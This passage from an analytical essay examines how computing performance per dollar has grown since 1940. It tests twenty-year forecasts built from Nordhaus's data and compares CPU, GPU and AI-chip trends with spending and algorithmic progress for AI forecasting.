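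With these qualifications, minicomputers are still a counterexample, though a less decisive one. Many makers competed on price throughout the 1970s, yet the cost of computation on their machines fell slowly. PC clone makers had Intel processors whose speed was rising by 28 percent a year or more, and competition pushed each of them to sell machines with the newest one. Minicomputer makers in the early 1970s were still building processors from many separate chips, so competition could cut their margins but could not give them a faster processor to sell.

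## What do uneven growth rates mean for forecasts of computing?

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence start with an estimate of how much computation some ability will need. To turn that estimate into a date, the forecaster has to work out when someone could afford the computation:

computation a project can buy = budget × performance per dollar

Suppose a project with a fixed budget needs 1,000 times as much computation as its money buys today. If performance per dollar grows 80 percent a year, the project becomes affordable in about 12 years. At 55 percent a year it takes about 16 years, and at 30 percent about 26.

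AI Impacts collected Nordhaus's figures as part of its work on AI timelines. It converted his average growth since 1940, 55 percent a year, to a tenfold gain roughly every five years, and his rate since 1980 to one every four. The group compared these with three other long-run estimates and found good agreement for recent decades. Its survey mentions the slow 1960s and 1970s, but its headline figures include only long averages and a slower rate for recent years. In Nordhaus's March 2002 estimates, only the 1950s came within ten percentage points of the 55 percent average.

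### Forecasts from 1960, 1980 and 2000

A forecaster with no theory of what drives progress can extend either the last decade's growth rate or the average rate over the whole record. The table shows 20-year forecasts from both rules, using the March 2002 rates because they follow calendar decades.

| Forecast made in | Gain expected from the previous decade's rate | Gain expected from the average since 1940 | Gain that followed |
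|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 10,300-fold | 16,900-fold | 180-fold |
| 1980 | 160-fold | 1,700-fold | 73,000-fold |
| 2000 | 127,000-fold | 6,000-fold | 88-fold (ordinary processors) or 48,000-fold (graphics processors) |

In 1960 both rules were far too optimistic. The rule based on the previous decade's rate was off by 1.8 orders of magnitude, and the rule based on the average rate by 2.0. In 1980 both were far too pessimistic, by 2.7 and 1.6 orders of magnitude respectively. Nordhaus's 2007 estimates halve the errors for 1960 but barely change those for 1980.

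Nordhaus's data end too early to check the forecasts from 2000. The result also depends on the hardware. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) estimated rates of improvement for ordinary processors (CPUs) sold since 2000, and chaining those rates gives the 88-fold gain. Compared with that gain, the forecast based on the previous decade's rate was too high by 3.2 orders of magnitude, and the forecast based on the average rate was too high by 1.8.

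Graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once, were first made for drawing images and later became the main hardware for AI. Nordhaus reported that in 2000 a home-built supercomputer cost at least $1,000 for every billion arithmetic operations a second. In late 2020, a home-built machine with three graphics cards cost about $2,800 and had a peak speed of about 90 trillion operations a second, or 3 cents per billion. After inflation, that is a gain of about 48,000-fold. By this measure, a forecast based on the previous decade's rate would have been about 2.5 times too high, and one based on the average rate would have been too low by a factor of about 8. The comparison overstates the later machine's performance, because chips rarely reach their peak speed on real work.

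Forecasting from the long-run average growth rate was safer than forecasting from the previous decade's rate. The long-run average was never off by more than a factor of 100, while the previous decade's rate was off by up to a factor of 1,000. But even the long-run average was usually off by a factor of 40 to 100.

The test is also easier than real forecasting, because nobody in 1960 had Nordhaus's estimates. Knight's published rates for the 1950s were above 80 percent a year, and extending those would have produced an even larger error.

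### What Nordhaus predicted

Nordhaus made his own forecasts at the end of his drafts. He used computer scientists' estimate that the human brain can perform 10^15 operations a second, a million times as many as the best personal computers of the day. The accuracy of that estimate does not affect the test of his price forecasts.

| Forecast | July 2001 draft | March 2002 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Stated growth rate for small machines | 60% | 80% |
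| Supercomputer with 10^15 operations a second | Within 6 years | Within 6 years |
| The same power for about $2,000 | 2025 | 2025 |
| The same power for $1 | 2040 | 2035 |

The two growth rates give the same date for the $2,000 machine, although they look very different. A million-fold gain takes 23.5 years at 80 percent a year, so a forecast starting in 2002 reaches it in 2025. At 60 percent a year it takes 29 years, which would put the date at about 2030. The July draft's date is right only if 60 percent is a logarithmic rate, and Nordhaus's table for that draft does give a logarithmic rate of 60.7 percent for the 1990s, which equals ordinary growth of 83 percent a year. So between the drafts he converted the rate to ordinary growth and did not become more optimistic.

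The step from $2,000 to $1 takes about 13 more years at 80 percent, which points to 2038, between his two dates.

IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer passed 10^15 operations a second in mid-2008, about a year after the date implied by Nordhaus's July draft and a few months after the date implied by his March draft. IBM had aimed to reach that speed in 2003 with an earlier project. Nordhaus's forecast was good, but it does not follow from the growth rate he stated. The fastest machine of 2001 did 7.2 trillion operations a second, so reaching 10^15 required a 138-fold gain, and six years of growth at 80 percent a year give only a 34-fold gain. Supercomputer speeds doubled every year. Part of such growth can come from larger budgets, so the forecast's success is weak evidence about performance per dollar.

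Whether the forecast about the $2,000 machine came true depends on numerical precision, the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Supercomputer rankings use 64-bit arithmetic. AI programs can mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips can process much faster.

| Precision | Hardware | Cost of 10^15 operations a second at peak |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, $1,599 in 2022 | $1,200 |
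| 16-bit | Average AI chip sold in late 2025 | $11,400 |
| 32-bit | AMD Radeon RX 9070 XT graphics card, $599 in 2025 | $12,300 |

These prices cover the chip or card but not the rest of the computer. Nordhaus's $2,000 is worth about $3,600 in 2025 money. At 8-bit precision, the forecast came true about three years early, even after adding the price of a basic PC. At 32-bit precision, the price in 2025 was still more than three times the forecast, and at 64-bit precision consumer cards are much slower still.

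Nordhaus also expected memory to grow a million-fold, but that forecast failed. His representative PCs of 2000 had about 200 megabytes. A $2,000 PC of 2025 might have 32 gigabytes, about 160 times as much.

If we start from the 32-bit price in 2025, performance per dollar would have to grow about 156 percent a year for the machine to cost $1 by 2035, or 87 percent a year for it to cost $1 by 2040. If we start from the 8-bit price in 2022, performance per dollar would have to grow only about 50 percent a year to reach $1 by 2040, which is close to the recent rate for AI chips.

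### Growth since 2000

Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's approach with SPEC benchmark results and processor release prices. Like him, they fitted a line that could bend at chosen years. They picked 2005 because Dennard scaling ended around 2004 and clock speeds then stalled, and 2015 because it divided the remaining years about evenly. They report rates in base-10 logarithms, so a listed decline of 19.5 percent a year means growth of 57 percent a year.

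| Period | CPUs, average of four tests | CPUs, many tasks at once | CPUs, one task at a time | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 57% | 80–82% | 29–43% | – |
| 2005–2015 | 23% | 27–29% | 15–21% | 39% (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | 10–13% | −13% to 6% | 21% |

After 2005, designers used extra transistors mainly to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. That helps a computer with many separate jobs, but not one with a single long calculation. The negative figure is for one test of floating-point speed, where the cost of computation rose. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and pandemic supply problems may have contributed, though the slowdown began before the pandemic.

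Coyle and Hampton conclude that the fall in the cost of computation slowed after the mid-2010s "but not earlier". That conclusion does not fit their own table well, because the average rate for CPUs dropped by 34 points in 2005 and by 20 in 2015, and three of the four tests show a statistically significant slowdown in 2005.

They also tried to combine the two kinds of chip, but had no data on how much of the world's computing GPUs did. Three different assumptions give growth of 4, 15 or 21 percent a year from 2015 to 2022.

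AI Impacts found a similar period of slow growth when it looked at the cheapest available hardware. Growth from about 2011 to 2017 was 15 to 26 percent a year, a pace at which a tenfold gain would take 10 to 16 years. The main conflicting evidence is the Muehlhauser and Rieber series, which grew about 34 percent a year from 2000 to 2014, more than twice as fast as Coyle and Hampton's CPU rates would imply. AI Impacts noted that this series seemed to drop off sharply at the end and to include only CPUs.

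Ordinary processors entered a second slow period around 2005, and after 2015 they improved more slowly than at any time in Nordhaus's postwar record. GPUs also improved more slowly from 2015 to 2022 than computers did in the 1970s. Buyers who could move their work from CPUs to GPUs escaped much of this slowdown, because the move itself brought a large one-time gain. Using Coyle and Hampton's CPU rate up to 2005 and their GPU rate afterwards gives a gain of only 640-fold from 2000 to 2020, compared with 48,000-fold for the home-built machines. Some of that gap comes from using peak speeds for the later machine, but much of it must come from the switch between kinds of chip, which a trend fitted within each kind leaves out.

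### AI chips since 2023

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates the average performance per dollar spent on AI chips each quarter. It multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits per operation, so that chips don't score higher just for using shorter numbers, and weights the 24 chips it covers by spending. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew about 49 percent a year after inflation.

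Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100 percent a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. An analyst who saw only one of these periods would have seen either a slump or a boom. The 49 percent average also holds over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance. That is a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar, or about 49 percent a year over nine years.

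Epoch AI's earlier estimate was around 30 percent a year (Rahman 2024, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*). The rise to 49 percent in its newer estimate is weak evidence of an acceleration, because the newer figure depends on which chips people bought as well as which were for sale.

Measured growth also depends on the choice of precision. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) uses peak speed at 32 bits, but according to its notes, AI training usually runs at lower precision, where chips are faster. Much recent engineering effort has gone into circuits for low-precision arithmetic, so a 32-bit series leaves out part of the gain. Both series count only the purchase price, not electricity or cooling.

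Prices also depend on who is selling. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average AI chip sold. Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's large margin. If competition reduced that margin, performance per dollar could jump even if the chips didn't improve. This would be a one-time gain, like the one from IBM's price cuts in the late 1970s.

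### How wide the range should be

Forecasters can treat the growth rate as a constant, as a range, or as a trend that changes. Nordhaus used a constant, the rate of the most recent decade. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) also gives one rate for each quantity it tracks, including 49 percent for AI chips, and forecasts that the main trends behind larger training runs will continue through 2030.

For AI chips, Epoch AI also publishes a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent growth a year, which over 20 years gives gains of about 470-fold to 25,000-fold. Even this wide range doesn't account for the chance that growth will shift to a different rate. The interval comes from resampling twelve quarters of data, so it reflects only the uncertainty about average growth in those quarters.

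Nordhaus's record offers a way to test a wider range. Suppose a forecaster had used the slowest and fastest decades since 1940 as the limits:

- In 1960 the limits were 59 and 67 percent a year, or gains of 10,000-fold to 28,000-fold over 20 years. The actual gain was 180-fold.
- In 1980 they were 29 and 67 percent, or 160-fold to 28,000-fold. The actual gain was 73,000-fold.
- In 2000 they were 29 and 80 percent, or 160-fold to 127,000-fold. GPUs finished inside the range and CPUs, at 88-fold, below it.

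A forecast that allowed for the full range of past growth rates would still have missed the actual rate in two cases out of three, and in all three for a buyer of ordinary processors.

Ten-year forecasts were much more accurate. Both rules, applied at the start of each decade from 1950 to 2000, had a typical error of about fourfold, with the last forecast scored on CPUs. The worst error was 16-fold for the previous decade's rate and 9-fold for the average. At 49 percent annual growth, a fourfold error shifts the forecast date for a given level of performance by about three and a half years. The average's typical 20-year error, about 70-fold, shifts it by more than ten. Errors grew so quickly with forecast length because the slow and fast periods each lasted about two decades, so the second decade added to the first decade's error instead of cancelling it.

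A forecaster who starts from 49 percent a year and allows for a 70-fold error in either direction gets a range of about 20 to 84 percent a year over the next 20 years. The true rate could easily fall outside that range, because 70-fold was only the typical miss and is based on just three past forecasts.

A regression whose trend changes every decade describes the past well, but its forecast extends the last segment, the rule that did worst in 1980. Steadily accelerating curves, as discussed earlier, fit the postwar record badly. To do better, a forecaster would need to know what caused the earlier shifts and whether those causes are present now.

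### Hardware prices, spending and algorithms

AI has recently advanced much faster than hardware prices have fallen, because companies are spending more and using better algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. A forecaster who mistook this for the rate of hardware improvement would overstate a single year's growth in performance per dollar several times over.

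Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Cheaper computation accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.4 a year, which is close to the measured improvement in AI chips.

Estimates of algorithmic progress are less direct. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in 2025. Gundlach and colleagues got about threefold by looking only at openly available models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. Putting threefold beside Epoch AI's figures gives a rough division:

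| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| More spending on training | 3.5 | 46% |
| Better algorithms | 3 | 41% |
| Cheaper computation | 1.4 | 13% |

The estimates cover different models and years, and Gundlach and colleagues measured the price of running models, not of training them. Even so, the division fits poorly with Epoch AI's 2026 statement that the story of AI progress "is dominated by scale". In these estimates, scale accounts for somewhat more than half, and cheaper hardware is the smallest part of it.

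Hardware improvements accounted for a larger share of the growth in computing power in the chip market as a whole. According to a recalculation from Epoch AI's sales data, spending on AI chips rose 56 percent between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, while performance per dollar rose about 80 percent. That was an unusually good year for hardware, as the Blackwell chips took over.

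Peak speed can also understate how much chips do in practice. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

For a forecast two years ahead, the uncertainty about hardware hardly matters. Growth of 84 percent a year instead of 20 percent makes a difference of a factor of about 2.4 over two years, which is less than one year's growth in training budgets. But budgets cannot keep growing at this pace for long. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year, and its spending has been rising fourfold a year. Three more years of that would take it to $2.6 trillion a year, and four to more than $10 trillion, about a third of the US economy. Forecasts that extend past the point where spending growth slows will depend much more on algorithms and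 hardware prices, and they will cover enough years for a shift in the hardware trend to matter.
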